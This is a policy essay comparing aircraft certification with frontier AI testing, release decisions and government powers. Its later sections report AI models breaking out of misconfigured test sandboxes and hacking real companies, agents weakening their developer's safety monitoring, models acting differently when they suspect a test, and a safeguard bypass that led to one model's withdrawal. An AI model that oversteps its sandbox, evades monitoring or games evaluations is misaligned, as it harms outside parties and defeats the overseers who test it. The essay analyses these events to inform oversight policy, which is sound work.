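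This suggests that, in aviation, the conditions attached to the money matter more than its source. EASA's price list does not tie the agency's income to a deadline. The time ranges in the House's air-taxi bill would not bind the FAA, which is probably for the best, because binding ones could give the tax-funded FAA the same last-minute rush as the fee-funded drug regulator.

### Who chooses the reviewer

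People often use "industry funding" for two different arrangements. Under EASA's fee system, the law sets the price, every applicant has to use the same authority, and the authority is paid even if it refuses approval. In the other arrangement, a company chooses its own reviewer and agrees a price with it, so a reviewer who refuses approval risks losing the next contract to a more agreeable one.

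An experiment in India shows how much this can matter. Many factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the rules for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The owners of the remaining factories continued to choose and pay their auditors.

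Auditors working under the old rules often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories also polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone, and the repeat measurements may explain much of it. A pollution reading is also easier to check than an analysis of an airliner's flight controls. Still, this is unusually strong evidence against letting a company pick its reviewer without anyone checking the reviewer's work.

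In American aircraft certification, the delegates resemble the Gujarat auditors more than the FAA's own staff do. Their employer selects them, pays them and can lay them off. The interference the FAA alleged at Boeing fits this pattern. The FAA can now reject a proposed ODA member, which limits the company's choice, but the company still pays the salaries. European manufacturers also pay their own checking engineers.

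Private reviewers don't have to depend on the applicant in this way. EASA already pays national authorities and accredited private bodies to do some of its certification and oversight work. In June 2026 its board moved part of the accumulated surplus from fees into the budget for this outsourcing (EASA, 2026). The money comes from industry, but EASA chooses and pays the reviewer, so an applicant that dislikes a reviewer's conclusions can't hire another one.

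Under this arrangement, the authority has to know enough about the work to choose a good contractor, and it has to check what the contractor does. If the only experts on a new technology work for the applicant, paying them through a central fund won't make them independent.

### Thin budgets and shutdowns

An authority that depends on taxes can run short of money for reasons unrelated to its work. The trust fund offers limited protection because the FAA can't spend the taxes in it until Congress passes a budget. In the autumn of 2025, a government shutdown lasted 43 days. The FAA planned to send home about 11,000 employees, a quarter of its workforce, and kept air traffic controllers and other essential safety staff at work without pay.

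Manufacturers suffer when this happens, and some of them lobby for their regulator. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA (2025)) asked for an on-time budget and "robust funding" for the FAA's certification service, including training and technical expertise, in its talking points for meetings with Congress in May 2025. Companies don't always want a weak authority, because a company with a finished aircraft wants somebody available to approve it. But it may also want that approval quickly, and an agency that relies on manufacturers to defend its budget is indebted to them even if it charges them no fees.

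The FAA has also had trouble keeping its experts. In the 2025 fiscal year it hired 60 aviation safety engineers and lost 91, and hired 338 inspectors and lost 424, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*. The agency planned to hire 90 engineers and 351 inspectors in 2026. If it lost as many people again, it would end the year with one fewer engineer and 73 fewer inspectors. The FAA's *2026 AVS Workforce Plan* (2026) counted 7,477 people in the safety organisation in January 2026, and fewer than two-thirds of the positions were for inspectors or engineers.

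The FAA told Congress that it had a growing backlog of aircraft certifications. For 2027 it asked for $5.3 million to add 45 people to oversee manufacturers and operators, 24 of them in aircraft certification. That is far less than a delayed airliner costs. If a few more FAA engineers could have shortened the 777-9's certification by even a week, Boeing would probably have been glad to pay for them. A compulsory fee would be one way to let it do so safely.

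EASA has been growing while the FAA has been losing engineers. EASA's 2026 budget authorises 700 temporary posts, 15 more than in 2025, and all of the net increase is in the grades that include its technical experts. EASA needs scarce specialists, so it benefits from being able to raise fees to match its workload without waiting for a vote on the whole EU budget. The Commission still has to agree to a new price list, however, and the EU budget still has to authorise the posts.

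One weakness of fees is that they rise and fall with the industry. When manufacturers launch few new aircraft, application fees bring in little, but the authority still needs its experts for the next project and for the aircraft already flying. Annual charges on certificate holders help because they continue through a slump. EASA's surplus from earlier years also gives it some protection.

Fee income doesn't guarantee prompt service either. Under the 2026 regulation, EASA can postpone work on a new application when it has an exceptional amount of work and too few people to do it. Before deciding, it must consider how much the application matters for safety, and it can't start charging until it starts the work.

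## Certifying neural networks in aircraft

More money and staff help an authority only if its experts know what evidence to ask for, and they are still working that out for neural networks. The accepted way to check aircraft software relies on engineers specifying what each part should do, and nobody does this for the parts of a trained network.

### How engineers trace ordinary software

Airliner software normally follows DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA accepts as a means of compliance. It sets five levels of rigour according to the worst effect a failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, level B for hazardous failures, level C for major ones and level D for minor ones. Level E software has no effect on safety.

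Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain that DO-178C links each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the results. For example, if the software has to warn the crew when cabin pressure gets too low, an engineer can point to the lines that compare the pressure with a threshold, and to tests with readings just above and just below it. The links also work in reverse, so somebody has to explain any line of code that serves no requirement.

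Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests have run. Code that the tests never run may mean that a test is missing, or that the program can do something its requirements don't include.

Now suppose a neural network gave the same warning. Engineers could still write the requirement and test the result. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, says that ordinary methods also still work for the code that multiplies and adds the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. But engineers can't trace the weights themselves back to what the aircraft needs.

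Measuring how much of the code has run doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage, because almost every part of a neural network does some work on every input. The avionics maker Collins Aerospace (2023) pointed out in a presentation that such a score can't reveal unintended behaviour or gaps in the training data.

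Failure modes and effects analysis is also less reliable for neural networks. The FAA warns that engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance, so their list of failures could be incomplete without anyone knowing.

### Frozen networks first

The FAA's roadmap distinguishes between "learned" AI, which engineers freeze after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service.

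With a frozen network, the applicant can test the exact version that will fly. The applicant can also collect data from airline service and train a better version on the ground, but has to show that each new version is safe. If a network keeps learning in flight, evidence about last month's version may not apply to today's. The FAA gives such systems low priority and suggests that they may need new regulations, perhaps with continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

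For frozen networks, the FAA wants to learn from real projects before it writes general guidance. It uses an issue paper to settle what evidence each project needs, as it did for the 787's composite structure, and encourages companies to begin with low-risk functions. In its roadmap, the agency also holds the designer responsible for whatever the network does and tells engineers to treat AI as a tool rather than a colleague. In 2024 it thought that common methods for the most critical frozen systems might be possible within three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report from June 2026, still concluded that certification needed significant advances.

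EASA started with general guidance that sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems work with people under their oversight, and level 3 systems can operate with little or no human involvement. These levels are separate from the software levels A to E, so a system that only advises the pilot could still need a strict software level if bad advice would be dangerous.

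EASA already applies its guidance to certification projects through special conditions, according to its second AI roadmap. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, for now, EASA will accept neural networks only at software level C or below, and only if engineers trained them on the ground with labelled examples.

The binding rules are less advanced. EASA (2026) published its first proposal, covering levels 1 and 2, on 10 November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March and that the agency had yet to respond to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. Meanwhile, in June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on level 3 and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

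Both authorities also want an industry standard that does for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, has been writing it since 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft by SAE International and EUROCAE, reported that SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and gave a target date of June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples should follow in 2027.

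The first edition of the standard will cover only frozen networks trained on labelled examples, up to level C, so applicants can't use it for a network whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

This limit is sensible, but a company that underrated a hazard, as Boeing did with MCAS, could apply a standard meant for safer functions to a dangerous one.

### What an applicant has to show instead

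Since engineers can't justify a network weight by weight, the authorities ask for evidence about its data, its performance and the systems around it.

The applicant first defines the *operating domain*, the conditions in which the network is supposed to work. For a camera system that finds runways, these might include distance, weather, time of day and runway type. The definition determines what the data must cover and when the system should switch itself off. Defining the domain well is hard, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, found that EASA offers only limited guidance on how to do so.

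Next, the applicant has to show that its data represents this domain and that the labels are correct. A network trained mostly on pictures of dry runways in daylight may do badly on a wet runway at dusk, even if its average score is high. Engineers also need to keep the test data separate from the training data. Otherwise they can't tell whether the network has learned to recognise runways or has memorised particular pictures.

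EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the network will perform on new data than on its training data, and evidence that small disturbances won't cause large errors. For some small networks, engineers can prove mathematically that no input within a given range produces a dangerous output, as researchers have done for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance algorithm. But Durand and colleagues judged these methods too slow and too limited for the larger networks that aircraft makers want to use.

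Durand and colleagues also disagree with EASA about explanations. EASA expects engineers to understand the network's behaviour well enough to justify it, and pilots to understand its output well enough to use it. Durand and colleagues think certification needs only measurements of how the whole system performs, because network designs change too quickly for anyone to certify their inner workings. That is reasonable where the tests closely resemble the conditions the system will meet in service. Where they don't, an explanation is more useful, because it might show that a network was relying on something irrelevant, such as the colour of the grass beside the runway.

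After approval, the operator has to watch for conditions drifting away from those in the training data. The review *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) found that practical guidance for this stage was still vague, or left the details to developers and operators.

The last safeguard is a conventional back-up. An ordinary software monitor checks the network's output and switches to a simpler system if something looks wrong. The FAA asks why, if the back-up is guaranteed to be safe, it isn't used all the time. One good answer is that the back-up may be less useful. For example, it might abandon a landing that the network could have completed. The applicant then has to prove that the monitor will detect the network's mistakes in time, which may be nearly as hard as proving that the network won't make them.

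### A network that suggests a cruising altitude

Collins Aerospace took one of the first neural networks through this process with the FAA. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude for an airliner to cruise at. An existing algorithm could do this but needed a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network.

Kyle Ford, an engineer at Collins, told a panel that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the company wanted to test the certification path itself (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The function suited that purpose. Collins and the FAA classed it as level D because it only advises the pilot, who decides what to do. A pilot can also take some time over a change of cruising altitude.

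The network was also easier to check than most, because engineers could presumably compare its answers with the old algorithm's. Camera images have no such reference, so somebody has to decide what the right answer is.

Collins gave the FAA a paper describing the network's design and the conditions in which it would operate. The paper also explained where the training data came from, how engineers selected it and how they trained the network. It reported tests showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. Collins froze the network, so the same input always produces the same output.

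The work with the FAA took more than a year. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it ended with an approved issue paper, which sets out how this evidence can satisfy the rules and applies to several of the FAA's minimum standards for equipment. The issue paper is an agreed means of compliance. It doesn't establish that any particular product complies, let alone provide evidence from years of airline service.

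A year is a long time for a function that can do so little harm, though later applicants should be able to reuse some of the work. The case shows that the FAA can accept a network without tracing its weights, but this network's mistakes would mostly waste fuel. The FAA's *New ATM Requirement* (2024), a presentation mainly about air traffic systems, listed "problems where wrong predictions are cheap" among those that suit machine learning, a category that does not include steering an airliner.

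### A failure rate for a runway detector

Durand and colleagues proposed a way to certify a network for a more demanding task. Two of them worked at Xwing, a company developing a pilotless cargo aircraft, and the third was at Stanford University. The network locates the corners of the runway in camera images taken during an approach. Ordinary software then calculates the aircraft's position from them.

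The proposal treats the network as a black box. A hazard analysis sets an acceptable failure rate, the applicant defines the operating domain, and tests estimate how often the network fails there. In the example, the network is allowed to miss the runway once in 10,000 approaches. This is far more lenient than the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures, because the aircraft can also navigate by satellite and radio signals. A monitor checks whether the network's confidence is high enough, whether the runway corners form a plausible shape and whether the calculated position has suddenly jumped.

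The example limit covers only runways the network misses. Reporting a runway in the wrong place could be more dangerous, so the safety of the whole system depends heavily on the monitor.

To calculate the failure rate, engineers multiply the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs, and add up the results. Suppose the network misses the runway in one foggy approach out of 100 and never misses it in clear air. If one approach in 100 is foggy, the overall rate is:

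1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 per approach

The network just meets the limit. At an airport where one approach in 10 is foggy, the same network would fail once in 1,000 approaches, which is ten times the limit. The accuracy of the result therefore depends on how well the applicant knows where and how the aircraft will fly.

Testing enough real approaches is also difficult, though far easier than proving the one-in-a-billion limit. By the rule of three, an applicant would need 30,000 approaches without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the limit of one in 10,000. Durand and colleagues had 3,488 test images from nine flights. Even if the network had handled every image correctly and each image counted as a separate approach, they could have shown only a failure rate below about one in 1,160. Images from the same flight resemble one another, so the real evidence was weaker.

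Durand and colleagues therefore added simulation. Their method picks a point in the operating domain, such as 3 nautical miles from the runway at a certain angle, and tests the network on an image for that point. It uses the results to build a simple statistical model of where the network fails. The model helps choose the next point to test, so the method tests more points near the boundary between success and failure. Finally, it weights the predicted failures by how often the aircraft will be in each situation.

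The demonstration varied only the distance and the angle of approach and was deliberately stopped after 33 rounds. The estimated failure rate was 5.8 in 1,000, 58 times the limit. The demonstration used this result to show that an applicant could then improve the network or switch it on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it met the limit.

They also proposed that a separate team should keep the test images from the developers. After a failure, the team could describe the kind of situation that caused it but not hand over the images. This would make it harder for developers to train the network to pass the test, though developers who get feedback from the same test set many times would still gradually learn what is in it.

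Thirty-three points can't rule out a small pocket of failures between them, and a real application would have to vary many more conditions. The simulated images must also resemble real ones, which the applicant has to confirm with test flights. Durand and colleagues acknowledge that EASA considers an estimated failure rate necessary but not sufficient. In 2023 Xwing was using the work to support its application to the FAA.

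### Why this fails for open-ended language

The calculation for the runway detector requires a complete list of operating conditions and the proportion of flights that will encounter each one. That information is not available for a system that accepts whatever a person chooses to write.

Engineers can't test every possible image of a runway, but they can manage because a few measurements, such as distance, angle, weather and light, describe most of what matters about an approach. Language is harder mainly because nobody has a similarly short list for it, rather than because of the number of possible inputs. Changing one word in a request can reverse the correct answer, and two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing.

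A company could collect a large sample of past conversations and measure how often a language model failed in them. The result would be valid for future conversations drawn from the same mixture. But the mixture changes as people find new uses for the model and some of them look for its weaknesses. Fog doesn't become more common because a runway detector fails in it. A person who finds wording that defeats a safeguard can use it again and tell others, so a failure that was one in a million during testing could become common within days.

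Freezing the model doesn't solve this, because the people using it still change. Durand and colleagues suggested restricting the runway detector to the conditions it handles well, but doing the same with a general-purpose model would remove much of the reason for building it.

Aviation has not yet had to solve this problem. EASA's first proposal leaves generative AI, which produces text or images, for a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Even Joby Aviation, an air-taxi company with an ambitious automation programme, uses machine learning for only three functions: navigating without satellite signals, detecting obstacles and recognising terrain. Approval has begun with narrow, frozen networks like these, whose engineers can say in advance what kinds of input the network will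 receive.

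## How frontier AI models are tested before release

An aircraft company has to wait until an authority accepts its neural network, but no law in the United States, Britain or the European Union requires an authority to approve a frontier AI model before release. Developers test their models anyway, and some let outsiders test them too. The testing of Claude Mythos 5.2, which the American company Anthropic launched in November 2026, shows which parts of the aviation procedure developers have adopted voluntarily and which are missing.

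### From tests to launch

Anthropic released the model in two forms on 9 November. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that want Claude Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In aviation terms, Anthropic is the applicant, and it wrote two sets of operating limitations for one design.

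Anthropic described its tests in a system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), shows that the card covers biological weapons, hacking and influence campaigns. The card also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack a model working for someone else. Anthropic also assessed how far the model could automate AI research and how likely it was to act against its developer's wishes.

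Anthropic's own policy sets thresholds for some of these risks. The company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher of the policy's two biology thresholds, which concerns help with novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic's audits of the model's conduct are also hard to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of transcripts the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a choice.

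Anthropic produced the evidence, as an applicant for aircraft certification would. It also wrote the closest thing the model had to a certification basis, which in aviation the authority sets. No outside body had to agree to Anthropic's thresholds or decide in advance which tests would count and what result would be a pass.

The testing of Mythos 5.2 also had no counterpart to aviation's conformity check. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested a snapshot of the model, which it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR (2026) dates its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the launch. If Anthropic changed the model after that, as the label suggests, METR tested a slightly different product from the one customers received.

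Anthropic also made the final decision on releasing Mythos 5.2. It sometimes decides against a release. In April 2026 it withheld an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because of the model's large increase in capabilities, as Anthropic explained in the system card. In aviation, the person who accepts the evidence acts for the authority, even if the applicant pays that person's salary, but nobody had that role for Mythos 5.2.

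### What METR could see

METR mainly studies whether models could automate AI research. In June 2026, it ran Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same family, on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities because too few of its tasks were hard enough.

Anthropic gave METR only a little extra information about Mythos 5 but much more about Mythos 5.1 in September. METR received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee (METR, 2026). It also had 10 business days to test the model itself, with the model's reasoning visible. METR based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic had told it, supplemented by its own tests.

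FAA engineers rely mostly on the applicant's evidence, but they can refuse the certificate until they get the data they want. METR sees only what the developer agrees to show. This limit matters more as models become too capable for METR's own tasks to measure, because more of its evidence then has to come from the company it is assessing.

Unlike an aviation designee, who usually works for the manufacturer but has the FAA's authority to accept or reject evidence, METR doesn't work for Anthropic, did these evaluations unpaid and has no authority over the release. It also made nothing like a finding of compliance when it evaluated another model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) noted that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with its own thresholds.

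METR drafts its summaries for Anthropic's system cards, Anthropic can review and edit them, and METR approves the final text. METR has some protection because it can refuse its approval, but readers can't tell what Anthropic changed. METR also depends on developers to invite it, which gives it a reason to avoid disputes with them. Designees in aircraft certification face pressure from their employers instead. They now have some legal protection against that pressure, while METR has none if a developer stops inviting it.

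METR sometimes gets much deeper access. Four days before Mythos 5.2 launched, it published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based on far more internal information.

Evaluators without an agreement with the developer find it harder to test a model. When several tried to test Fable 5 after its launch, the model refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. On one benchmark, the weaker model handled every task. The safeguards worked as Anthropic intended, but they made it hard for outsiders to measure Fable 5 itself.

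### Official testers and their powers

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, can't demand access to a model or stop its release. Kelly (2026) writes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of the tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so with one of its models. The institute did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, as it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). By contrast, a manufacturer that wants to sell airliners in Europe must submit every model to EASA.

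The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, is in the same position. According to the consultancy EY, the government announced voluntary agreements in May 2026 under which several developers would give CAISI access to models before release. CAISI can't compel a developer to sign such an agreement, and it has no power of its own to block a model.

In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump told officials to design a broader voluntary framework. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified process that measures hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing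 the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Under the framework, officials cannot demand access to a model or stop its release. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance clearance. Officials decide how capable a model is at hacking, which is different from deciding whether its safeguards are good enough. The process is also less predictable than aircraft certification. An aircraft applicant can read most of the rules before it starts designing, but an AI developer may learn about the classified tests only when officials choose to share their assessment.

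The European Commission has much stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). It can demand documents and access to a model, appoint independent experts to examine it, and tell the provider to withdraw it if it is already on sale.

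A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model. The Commission can stop a model, much as an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft, but it has to build the case itself. In aviation, the burden of proof starts with the applicant.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used an export law to restrict two Anthropic models. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

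Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. The department has often sent such letters to companies exporting semiconductors to China, according to Just Security. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* identifies the letter to Anthropic as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

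Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Reuters reported that he feared military intelligence use in China, Russia and other countries of concern. The second provision fits the order poorly, because the order covered foreigners from every country, whatever they wanted the model for.

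It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. The Commerce Department had issued three advisory opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The best counterargument is that a foreign laboratory could train a copy of the model on many of its answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners exempt compiled programs, even though people can reconstruct the source code from them. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order on 23 June.

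Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered evidence only verbally, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The evidence came from a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

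Anthropic objected that this was a narrow bypass of little value to an attacker. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that three less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. It argued that withdrawing models over such findings would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but others can repeat its comparison with publicly available models. The government may have had other, undisclosed evidence.

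Anthropic also wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. Four members of the House, two from each party, raised similar concerns in a letter to Lutnick, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked what standard he had applied, whether other models had the same ability and whether Anthropic had been offered a chance to fix the problem first.

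The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and reported that it stopped the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than the old one did.

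The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power to help test them.

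### How this compares with a grounding

Some of this resembles the grounding of an aircraft. The government stopped the use of a product, the manufacturer devised a repair, and official experts tested it before the product returned. Anthropic could act much faster than an airline because the model ran on computers it could control remotely. But a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies.

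The FAA grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes and the 787 after two battery failures. Officials withdrew Fable 5 three days after its launch, although nobody had reported any harm from it. Acting early can be right for software, since a successful attack could spread before anyone responds. But it requires good evidence and a clear standard, because there is no accident to show that the danger is real.

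The lack of a standard was the larger problem. The FAA has to identify an unsafe condition, and it has a record of what the design was supposed to achieve. Commerce had no agreed rule for how well a model must resist attempts to bypass its safeguards. US officials and the UK institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but neither had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, so officials had no earlier finding to compare with the Amazon report when it arrived.

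Since then, Anthropic has been drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Scores like these would help officials treat companies consistently, but someone would still have to choose the score at which a model must be taken offline.

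The export law had another weakness as a substitute for the power to ground a model. It stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A company that checked passports could have complied and still sold the model to American criminals.

Lutnick's order came ten days after the White House had said its new framework imposed no mandatory licence. On the day he relaxed the order, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. A formally voluntary framework can be hard to refuse if officials have just taken a competitor's model offline.

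### Break-ins during testing

All these official powers concern access to a model or its release, but in 2026 several models caused damage while their developers were still testing them.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

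The company partly blamed the configuration, but it also concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. It also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour to "low", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Other developers had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

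OpenAI has also disclosed that its agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December 2026. In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare data, and the Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An aircraft manufacturer that identifies a serious defect must normally report it within a day.

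In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent but said it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported.

An uncertified aircraft needs an experimental certificate, which confines its early test flights to an assigned area. The AI tests needed no permit from any authority. The models were assigned to a *sandbox*, a computing environment that is supposed to be cut off from real systems, but no outside inspector had to check that it was. In Anthropic's four cases, the models were roughly like a pilot who is flying a real aircraft but believes he is in a simulator.

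For now, developers set the restraints themselves. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and monitored everything the model did, including its reasoning. It also required an alignment evaluation before its staff could use the model. That evaluation is somewhat like an aircraft's experimental certificate, except that the company issues it rather than a regulator.

Newer models may also need less restraint. In Anthropic's tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Even at the lower rate, a developer that runs thousands of such tests still needs a working sandbox.

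Criminal law offers limited help. Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the main US hacking law generally requires intent, which is absent when a test is misconfigured. The European Commission may have a stronger case. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters, although some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

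## Proposals for mandatory outside testing of AI models

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a law to regulate AI through agencies like the FAA. Frontier models would have to undergo technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that did not meet high safety standards. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Amodei made the proposal two days before the Commerce Department's order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

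Amodei compared AI models to aircraft, cars and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. In an earlier call for third-party testing, Anthropic had listed aerospace among the industries that already have testing regimes, and argued that its own safety policy was not enough because it relied on the decisions of a single private company.

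Amodei had previously favoured weaker rules. In 2023 and 2024 he could not tell what the worst risks would be, and he feared that early laws would create pointless work and miss the real dangers. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own policy, and Amodei writes that under a fixed list of requirements, 95 per cent of the compliance effort can easily go into things that turn out to matter very little. So Anthropic supported laws requiring developers to disclose their tests and report serious incidents. He now considers the dangers clear enough for binding rules, and his main example is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April.

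He also doubts that the aviation comparison will last. The most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material usable in weapons, and he thinks they may then need stricter controls than airliners do.

### Which companies and which risks

Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. It would apply to a developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, an operation being a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each of the model's weights and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights that trained on 17 trillion tokens would just cross the line:

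6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 10²⁵

The developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This second condition exempts start-ups and universities, however large a model they train.

Aviation has no such exemption. A small company certifying an airliner would have to meet the same safety rules as Boeing, because the rules depend on the aircraft, not the applicant's income. Anthropic's proposed exemption is reasonable while dangerous models are very expensive to train. But the cost may fall, and Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make more sense. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

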